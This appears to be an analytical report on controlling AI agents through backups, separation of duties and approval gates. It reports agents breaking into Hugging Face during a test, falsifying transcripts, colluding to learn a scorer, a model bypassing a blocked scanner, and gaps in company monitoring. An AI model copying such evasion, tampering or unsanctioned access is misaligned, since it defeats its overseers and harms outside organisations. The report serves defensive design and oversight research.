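At least one copy should be in a different account, preferably with a different provider. Using a different provider also protects against the first provider's mistakes. It helps if the backup system fetches the data itself, because the agent's machine then needs no credentials for the backup storage.

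Protecting a checkpoint doesn't help if it already contains the harm. A fingerprint can prove that nobody has changed a copy since the system made it, but not that its contents were harmless at the time. How much work is lost by restoring a clean copy depends on the backup schedule. The older version of Railway's documentation lists daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 days and monthly copies kept for 89 days.

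| The harm began | Age of the newest clean copy |
|---|---|
| 3 days ago | 3 to 4 days |
| 10 days ago | 10 to 17 days |
| 30 days ago | 30 to 60 days |
| 90 days ago | No clean copy |

To choose the right copy to restore, staff need an independent record of when the harm began, because the agent may have falsified the date in its own log.

Finally, staff have to rehearse restoring from backups. An intact backup may still be useless, for instance if it is encrypted and the only key was on the deleted volume. Crane said he hadn't known that his backups were in the same volume as the data. A rehearsal that assumed the whole volume was gone would have revealed this before the agent deleted the volume. Railway's volume backups can be restored only into the same project and environment, so a rehearsal anywhere else needs another kind of copy.

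### Separation of duties

Giving different parties control over acting, recording and restoring is an example of separation of duties, the principle that no single party should control a whole sensitive operation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes this principle as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes another control, AU-9, as requiring that audit information be protected, including from unauthorised modification and deletion. For act-then-verify, the two controls mean that an agent shouldn't validate its own actions, and that the account it acts from shouldn't be able to edit or delete the log.

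Some popular agents lack this separation even within their own software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents. In all four, the software that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the software that processes incoming text. If the text processing comes under hostile control, the file restrictions, including any on the log file, offer much less protection than an operator might expect.

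Jing built and tested a system with separate components: a planner proposes an action, a gate applies fixed rules to it, an executor runs it, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Each approval works only once and only for the exact file the gate examined. The system, combined with a sandbox that restricts what a program can do on the machine, greatly reduced the share of harmful actions that ran.

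It also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of the tasks. The refusals happened because the gate allowed work in folders where the sandbox didn't allow writing, so a better configuration might avoid many of them. The refusals also result from checking actions beforehand, so a system that acts first and only separates the log from the agent wouldn't necessarily have them.

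The log contained every required step when only one program wrote at a time, but it lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lock that admits one writer at a time eliminated the loss but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. An operator who had tested the system with a single agent would have seen a complete log and might not have discovered the losses until several agents ran together. Losing a random tenth of the records is a nuisance when errors are honest, but an adversarial agent that could choose to act when the log was busy would have a better chance of leaving no entry.

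Separate accounts are not enough if the parties behind them cooperate. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, people can't approve their own requests, but agents can get around this rule by routing requests through one another. The tests don't cover this kind of collusion. A company that uses one agent to act, another to validate and a third to manage the backups has three sets of credentials, but the same model may be behind all three. Only a person, or a simple program that takes no instructions from any agent, should therefore be able to delete logs or checkpoints.

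## What has been observed of agents working against checks

The best-documented case of AI agents acting against a check is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

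### From the first alert to the discovery

The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared server at OpenAI | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
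| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | OpenAI found the intrusion and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Reached the public internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found that its agents were probably responsible |

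The first alert came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face. The staff who handled it traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. Another OpenAI team had noticed similar behaviour in late May. On the timing condition, the company discovered the problem early enough, but nobody with the authority to act understood the warning, and no adequate response followed.

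OpenAI undid the intrusion it found on 5 July by taking the server offline, revoking the agents' credentials and moving to a fresh copy, which erased their messages. Two days later, agents had reached the internet and were writing to one another again. The research model had trained while agents already had a message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and rebuilding a server doesn't remove what a model has learned.

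The agents also left behind material from their intrusion. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found it and used it to regain administrator access. The material let them create new credentials whenever they wanted, so they didn't need a permanent foothold of their own.

OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the two cases if the agents had left its own systems alone. The alert on 19 July concerned those systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in. The two companies' records were matched nine days after the first intrusion.

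By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Undoing the agents' actions could not reverse the disclosure of the repositories.

### What the agents expected the check to be

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three people to study how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

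Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. But within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the secret code for any task without solving it, and submitting that code would have earned them a pass.

The agents held back because they expected a second check. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a model would read their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped that other agents' stored test records would reveal how the scoring worked.

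A check that agents expect can therefore make their behaviour worse. These agents avoided a simple form of cheating because they expected a transcript review, but they could still reach other systems, so they did something much more harmful instead. Tighter limits on what they could reach would have mattered more than a stricter review.

### The state of the record

METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified entries in 96 of them, or roughly 7%. All the falsification it found was small and consisted of obvious tests. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some wanted to remove existing evidence, but METR found no case of an agent doing so.

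The stored record therefore seems not to have been altered, but some of what it contained was false. The 7% figure may be too low, because METR's automated search missed falsification in at least one transcript where the researchers already knew of it, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. METR thinks large-scale undetected tampering is unlikely, because it would expect to have found some intermediate cases too.

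More of the record was missing than false. On their last visit, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The rest seems to have been lost for technical reasons. Some of the agents' machines had restarted, which wiped recent entries, and some transcripts ended early. Agents also tried to cause such losses, but METR found no evidence that they succeeded in the period it studied.

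OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs or to different sets of runs, since OpenAI was also describing behaviour in training. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own and did not try to confirm OpenAI's claims.

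The inquiry had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, before the agents took over more of the company's own systems. The researchers could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves, and they couldn't run the research model that had done most of the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the cases it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

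A more serious problem was the amount of material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so the researchers gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another copy of the model for a second opinion, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem.

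The best available investigation of agents working against a check, by METR, relied on a validator that wasn't independent of those agents. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. It says people couldn't have done the same work in the time available without such help.

### Would other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the activity. One is a model that reviews certain actions before they run. In preliminary tests on recordings from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym tests with its coding product's software and standing instructions, which tell the agent to stay within bounds. With these, the agent's tendency to break into other systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

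OpenAI also uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one model reads the reasoning another writes as it works. The company had used this mainly on its internal coding agents and wasn't running it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

These claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about their actions. One noted in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and a monitor that read this would have easily recognised the problem. But the agents seem to have assumed that nobody scoring them would read their reasoning. They might have written less if they had expected a monitor, so testing one on recordings can't show how well it would have worked during the runs.

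Earlier alerts hadn't stopped the run either. An extra day's warning would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently from their colleagues on 27 June. OpenAI's newer rule is meant to change that decision by having staff pause the activity if they can't quickly dismiss a serious alert.

The fall to less than 1% is large, but it is an average. If it applied equally to all 700 agents that joined the attack, up to seven would still have taken part. Those seven might never have found one another, but METR traces the first way into Hugging Face's systems to a single agent, whose discovery hundreds of others then used.

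The reviewing model examines actions before they run, so its success would support blocking review more than checking actions and undoing them afterwards.

### Working against a check without a lasting aim

The agents' motives seem to have been fairly narrow. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate.

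Many of these agents were adversarial towards the scorer. There is much less reason to call them scheming, because neither report shows that they were hiding a lasting aim from the people in charge. Whenever METR saw an agent reason about falsifying its transcript, its purpose was to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

That difference matters for predicting what such agents will do next, but it matters less to people who rely on the record, because a false entry written for a scorer also misleads an investigator who reads it later.

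The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain as a wish to pass a test. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board. Together, the agents learned things about the scoring system that no single agent could have both learned and reported back. One agent, for example, submitted its task in a way that let the others see part of how the scorer ran. A defender who estimates what one agent could find out about a check will therefore underestimate what hundreds can find out together.

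Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away, and another avoided the most damaging actions.

### Gaps in monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI

The agents at OpenAI acted against a scorer in a test. At Anthropic, METR studied whether a company's ordinary monitoring would catch agents acting against that monitoring. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks there in early 2026 looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. This was the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning one in which outside evaluators get access to internal systems and staff much as employees do.

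METR (2026) reports that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but was much less likely to catch any particular attack. Rein found that some agent activity escaped monitoring and that monitors could be misled. He suspected another 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained. Anthropic fixed one of the gaps within a day. METR says none of the findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

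Rein expected an investigation after the fact to catch most attacks, as long as the agent hadn't already interfered with the monitoring. He thought such interference was plausible but at least moderately difficult. Act-then-verify is particularly vulnerable to it because the agent has some time between acting and being checked in which to affect the check. Blocking review takes place before the action runs, so that action can't weaken the review, though an earlier one could.

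Much of the protection at the time came from the models' limitations. METR tested whether models could tell good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls from bad ones, using 16 of each. The best model got 59% right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12 questions. In another test, Opus 4.6 needed a lot of help from a person to mislead the monitors.

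The models also knew little about how Anthropic's monitoring worked. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring rested on this ignorance, and that a misaligned model with full knowledge of the system could probably get away with serious attacks. Ignorance is a poor permanent safeguard, particularly when Claude writes much of Anthropic's code. It could also be lost without any change to the monitoring, for example if the company trained a new model on the relevant code.

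METR and Redwood Research found similar problems at OpenAI in a separate review that ended on 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. They also estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic on its stronger models was subject to monitoring. An adversarial agent that could tell which traffic was unmonitored would try to do harm in that traffic.

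Companies and evaluators have only begun to do this kind of work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that the assessment at Anthropic and the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident both involved few people, were brief and covered a narrow range of activity. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The review at OpenAI fell well short of that. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

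### How large the risk is

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also tried to judge the overall risk by asking whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what harmful things they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards), and concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three.

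Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it going. The findings from Anthropic suggest that staff could easily have shut down a small one. The agents would have had to take further risky steps to protect it, and METR thought they would probably make a mistake that ended the deployment. Anthropic was also working on security improvements that Rein expected to make the specific route he had found unlikely to work.

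The assessment describes agents as they were in February and March. Four months later, OpenAI's agents organised an attack by hundreds of participants and found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. These were different models with some safeguards off, and their task called for exactly those skills, so this doesn't refute METR's judgement of the agents at Anthropic. But it suggests that a judgement based on what agents can't yet do needs frequent revision.

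### The UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters.

The evaluation consisted of 122 runs on several models. According to an AISI post quoted by Cyber Daily, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of them. AISI counted 19 such actions in all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference would make Mythos 5 the more dangerous model only if both had a similar number of runs.

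AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), reports that none of the attempts succeeded and that AISI knows of no harm. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July through unusual data transfers. It began an investigation within an hour, then stopped the tests. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, but some of the actions may still have been up to three days old when it noticed them. The agents' failure prevented harm in this case. If one of the actions had succeeded, AISI might have found it too late.

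The agents may not have understood that they were doing anything wrong. According to Out-Law, AISI listed five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. An agent in the middle of a cybersecurity exercise might mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. The 10 runs therefore probably include both honest error and deliberate evasion. They also provide little evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary work, where companies give clearer instructions and leave the filters on.

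### When a model recognises a test

Harmful behaviour in a test at least shows that an agent can behave that way. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may have recognised the test. Recognising a test gives an honest agent no reason to act differently, but it gives an adversarial agent a strong reason to behave well, since a bad result could lead its developers to retrain it or restrict its access.

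Suppose a model recognises a share $g$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest it does harm with probability $q$, as it would in real work. The tests then show harm at a rate of

$$(1-g)\,q$$

If 1,000 independent test runs show no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of harm in tests is below about 0.3%. The upper limit on $q$ is then also about 0.3% if the model never recognises a test, 0.6% if it recognises half of them, 3% if it recognises 90%, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs give no information about its behaviour in real work.

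Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. The developer also has to estimate $g$, which is difficult because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

The same doubt applies to tests of ability. The models at Anthropic did badly when METR asked them to judge ideas for evading controls. A scheming model that recognised the purpose of those questions could have answered wrongly on purpose. Nothing in METR's account suggests this happened, and the models made similar mistakes when Rein had them attempt attacks. But a low score is weaker evidence of inability when the model might benefit from scoring low.

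OpenAI's much lower rate of break-ins under product conditions also has two possible explanations. The agents may have followed the instruction to stay within bounds, in which case the improvement should last as long as the instruction does. Or they may have taken the familiar product software as a sign that they were being watched, in which case the improvement could disappear wherever an agent concludes that it is not being watched. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by giving the same instruction in an unfamiliar setting and then removing it in the familiar one.

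Recognizing a test can also make an agent's results look too bad, because an agent that thinks a target is imaginary may attack it more freely than it would attack a real company. This doubt applies less to the Hugging Face case, since agents there often wrote that the company's systems were outside their task.

Hiding a test inside real work is easier than imitating real work in a test. A company can use the same software, permissions and kinds of request that the agent sees every day, and place a harmless opportunity to misbehave among them. Embedded evaluators are better placed to do this than outsiders who can only send questions to a model. But a test in which real harm is impossible will always differ from real work in some way, and a capable model may learn to spot the difference.

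### Should designers already assume an adversary?

One reading is that most of the risk still comes from honest mistakes. The two incidents in July came from cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off, and OpenAI's test included many tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI calls its own case an outlier that required a rare combination of events. In Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary internal use, attempts to get around restrictions were very rare, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database appears to have made a mistake. On this reading, a company gains most from better backups, narrower permissions and quicker audits, and a system that treats every agent as hostile would slow useful work for little benefit.

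The other reading is that designs should already assume an adversarial agent. Hundreds of agents have worked against a check they believed existed, and some falsified their own records. A task they couldn't complete honestly and a way to reach other systems were enough, without any hidden long-term aim, and ordinary work can supply both. OpenAI draws this lesson for security, advising organisations to expect that models may attack the controls around them and never to rely on a single control.

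The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how often harm happens and the other about how bad it can get. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, and one in a thousand is an honest error that costs \$200. If the company finds and reverses 95% of these errors, the remaining 50 cost \$10,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that an agent deliberately does the worst thing its permissions allow and nobody can reverse it. If a limit keeps that loss to \$5,000, the expected cost is \$50 a year, and the company should focus on honest errors. If the agent can expose a customer database and cause a \$2 million loss, the expected cost is \$20,000 a year, twice that of the remaining honest errors.

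The 1% is invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure. But the company can control the size of the worst loss without knowing how likely an agent is to cause it.

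## When an action must wait for approval

A company that can't keep the worst loss small can still make the riskiest actions wait until someone has checked them. Each check takes time and attention, so the company has to decide which actions need one.

### Prevention and detection

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. The monitor checks each step before the program takes it and stops the program if the step would break a rule. One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it stops the program at the first attempt to send a message afterwards.

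Such a monitor can enforce only rules that a program breaks at some definite step, because it can't observe what the program will do later or would have done with different data. "Salaries must not leak" isn't such a rule, because whether a message gives away a salary can depend on whether the message would have been different if the salary had been. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also stops harmless messages.

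*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can stop from actions it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody logs in for a set time after a failure, because it can refuse the login. If the rule is that the system answers every request within a set time, the monitor can detect a violation but can't prevent it, because it can't stop time from passing.

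Under act-then-verify, the validator checks an action after the agent has taken it, so it can't block that action and has to rely on undo. It may be able to stop the agent's next action.

According to Schneider, blocking works only if the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and the program cannot change the monitor. He also warns that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author has identified.

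### Comparing the two designs

Let $p$ be the chance that an action is harmful and $L$ the loss if nobody intervenes. Under act-then-verify, the validator finds the harm in time with probability $d$, and the undo then leaves a share $r$ of the loss. The expected loss per action is

$$pL\,[dr + (1-d)] = pL\,[1 - d(1-r)]$$

Under blocking review, the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability $b$, and each review costs $c$, whether or not the action is harmful. The expected cost per action is

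$$pL\,(1-b) + c$$

Blocking is therefore the better choice when

$$pL\,[b - d(1-r)] > c$$

The term in brackets is the share of the loss that blocking prevents minus the share that checking afterwards recovers. A late or easily fooled validator lowers $d$, and effects that have left the system raise $r$.

In two invented cases, one action in 10,000 is harmful and would cost \$1,000,000, so $pL$ is \$100.

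| | $d$ | $r$ | $b$ | Expected loss if checked afterwards | Expected loss if blocked, before review costs | Most that blocking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good undo | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | \$9.75 | \$10.00 | Nothing |
| Poor undo | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | \$80.00 | \$30.00 | \$50.00 |

Blocking actions until a reviewer approves them is worth up to \$50 an action when the undo is poor, but it does slightly worse than checking and undoing afterwards when the undo is good, even if reviews are free. A reviewer who earns \$60 an hour and spends two minutes on each request costs \$2 a request. Delays and useful actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses add to that cost.

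The comparison is between approval alone and the later check alone, but the company can use both. If the two checks make independent mistakes, adding approval to the later check saves \$8.78 an action in the first case and \$56 in the second. If approval catches only harms that the later check would have found anyway, the saving in the first case falls to \$4.50.

### Inputs that an adversarial agent can change

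A company can estimate these numbers for honest errors from past incidents. For an adversarial agent, $p$ depends on the agent's goals and whether it detects an opportunity. The company only needs to know whether $p$ is above the point at which blocking costs less than the harm it prevents. In the second case, with reviews at \$2 each, this point is one in 250,000. But showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is lower would take about 750,000 independent actions without harm, and an agent waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same record.

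The agent also influences $d$, $r$ and $b$ by choosing which action to take. The 0.95 in the first case is an average over many kinds of harm. If the later check never detects one kind and the agent chooses it, $d$ is zero and blocking is worth up to \$90 an action, assuming the reviewer still catches 90% of harmful actions of that kind. If the reviewer never recognises them either, $b$ is also zero and blocking adds nothing. The company then has to limit the loss or withdraw the permission.

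A cautious designer would therefore compare the two designs by the most damaging action each could let through, instead of by their averages.

### When the loss has no clear limit

For some permissions, such as trading on a market or releasing software to every customer, nobody may be able to estimate $L$. Even a known $L$ can mislead if a single loss would end the company, because the company wouldn't survive to benefit from a good average. In either case, the company should limit the possible loss in a way the agent can't change, then apply the rule to the limited loss. If it can't, it should require approval whatever the cost per action, or not give the agent the permission at all.

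The US Securities and Exchange Commission faced this problem with automated trading. It adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 and explained why in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. If a faulty program kept ordering 300 shares at \$20 each and staff took two minutes to notice, it could place 120,000 orders worth \$720 million.

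The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. According to SEC staff, brokers must stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total, that exceed a reasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. A person couldn't approve 1,000 orders a second, so programs apply the limits. Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

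Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows what can happen without such a check. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over \$460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

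Knight could check results through its main risk tool, which showed the firm's positions after each trade. Senior staff saw a large position building up as the market opened, but the tool sent no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The account had a \$2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could enforce it. Knight ended up with about \$6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

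Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began making the same error. In the notation above, $r$ can be greater than 1.

The rule had already applied to Knight for about a year, and the firm had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. But it hadn't considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A rule about blocking is therefore not enough without a test that the block works.

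This was a software fault, and nobody was trying to avoid the limits. Trades are also easier to check automatically than most of what an AI agent does, because every order has a price and a size. An email has no comparable numbers, though a program can still count refunds, deletions or recipients.

Brokers that check orders before trading still need to review them afterwards. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, also describes post-trade reviews that look for manipulation. Each order in a manipulative pattern may be within the limits, so reviewers can see the pattern only by looking at many orders together.

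### Which actions should wait

The same reasoning gives different answers for five common types of action.

| Action | What someone can recover afterwards | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Nearly everything, if a system saves earlier versions | Act, then check |
| Merging code into a shared project | The old code, but not what the new code did while it ran | Act, then check, with approval before release |
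| Sending data outside | Almost nothing once somebody has read it | Approval, unless a rule already allows this data to go to this recipient |
| Granting permissions | The permission, but not what someone did with it | Approval every time |
| Changing logs or backups | The setting, but not unwritten entries or deleted copies | Approval by someone the agent can't instruct, or no access |

A bad edit to a draft usually does little harm and is easy to spot and undo, so requiring approval would take more work than it saves. Merged code is similar as long as nobody runs it. At companies that automatically release merged code to customers, the merge itself must wait for approval.

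When an agent sends data outside, $r$ is close to 1 and checking afterwards recovers almost nothing. The value of blocking is then roughly $pLb$, so even a mediocre reviewer who can block the action limits the loss more than an excellent check the next morning.

A company has to sort actions by their effects, because the same effect can look different to different software. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) gives the example of an agent publishing data, which may appear as a typed command, a tool call or a change in a hosted session. Wang proposes a common record that includes who owns the destination, who can see it, which account the agent uses and whether the action can be reversed. The record also covers whether the action can be held until it is approved, since some systems report an action only after it has happened. In a test on 96 recorded cases, decisions about which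 actions needed review were worse without the facts about the destination. The test used Wang's own system and a benchmark that isn't public.

If an agent has no use for a permission, forbidding the action is safer than requiring approval, but people don't always forbid it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which participants set rules for an agent's simulated working day. The agent never needed private data, so banning access to it would not have blocked any of the agent's tasks. Of 35 participants, 10 chose the ban, 2 allowed access, and 23 told the agent to ask each time.

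### Why permissions, logs and backups are different

An agent needs approval to grant a permission or switch off a log because these actions affect how well people can find and undo everything else it does. This applies even though an administrator can often undo either action with one command.

Suppose a company uses the design with the good undo for 10,000 actions a year. Its expected loss is \$9.75 an action, or \$97,500 a year. The agent then switches off the log that the validator relies on, and nobody notices. This reduces $d$ to zero and raises the expected loss to \$100 an action, or \$1,000,000 a year. Switching off the log destroyed nothing by itself, but it added \$902,500 to the expected annual loss. The real increase could be larger, because an adversarial agent may act more often once it knows it is unobserved.

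Undoing the change also leaves some of its effects in place. Turning the log back on doesn't produce the entries that the system failed to write, and restoring the longer storage period doesn't bring back copies that have already expired. Revoking a permission doesn't remove accounts that someone created with it.

A later check may also depend on a log or backup that the agent has just changed. This would violate Schneider's condition that the program must not be able to change the monitor.

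The system that makes the change must also enforce the approval. Basin and colleagues use permissions as an example of something most subsystems can observe but not control. A monitor inside a coding tool may detect that the company's account system has given the agent new rights, but only the account system can withhold them.

Such changes should be rare in ordinary work, so approving them takes little time. If an agent requests three a week and a person spends ten minutes on each, review takes 26 hours a year.

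### Held effects

A company can also let the agent finish its work but delay the outside effect. For example, an email can wait in an outbox for four hours while the agent moves on to another task. If the validator finds a problem in that time, it deletes the email before anyone reads it.

The delay changes $r$ but not $d$. Suppose the actions in the poor-undo case are messages, and the validator finds 40% of the harmful ones during the delay, the same share as before. Cancelling a message before it is sent prevents all of its harm, so the expected loss falls from \$80 to \$60 an action. Nobody has to approve each message, but every message arrives four hours late.

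If the system releases a delayed message automatically when nobody objects, an adversarial agent can prepare it just before a holiday or when the validator has a backlog. For serious actions, the system should hold the message until someone approves it. Some useful messages will then wait too long, and someone has to be responsible for clearing the queue.

The system also has to release exactly what the validator checked. If the agent can still edit a message after the check, the approval doesn't apply to the message that goes out.

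### Automated review at a boundary

Another option is to let the agent work freely in a sandbox and review only actions that reach outside it. OpenAI introduced this in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or refuses each request to act outside the sandbox. It considers what the user asked for, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action.

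An example of 10,000 Codex actions illustrates how the reviewing agent is used inside OpenAI. Of these actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3. At two minutes per request, a person would have needed 24 hours to review all 720 requests and six minutes to review the 3 that Codex brought to the user.

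Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, such as moving data or weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of actions that came from planted instructions to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. This rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and changes to data, though they considered many of the additional actions it allowed too minor to refuse. The reviewer would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of recorded runs.

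These results are good for honest errors and known kinds of attack, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system doesn't protect against scheming. A scheming agent can make its request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. About 93% of the actions in their illustration took place in the sandbox, so the design depends heavily on the sandbox limiting the damage. They also found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

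Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the reviewer misses 9.7% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries five times has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. Codex therefore ends the task after repeated refusals.

### Pausing a whole session

A reviewer who sees one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence. OpenAI had this problem with the long-running model that posted its contest results in public. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish. In another case, a scanner blocked one of its steps, and the model reached the same result through steps the scanner did not recognise. The model's own text openly described what it was doing, so the approval system failed even though the evidence was available.

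OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It then built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added the session monitor. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

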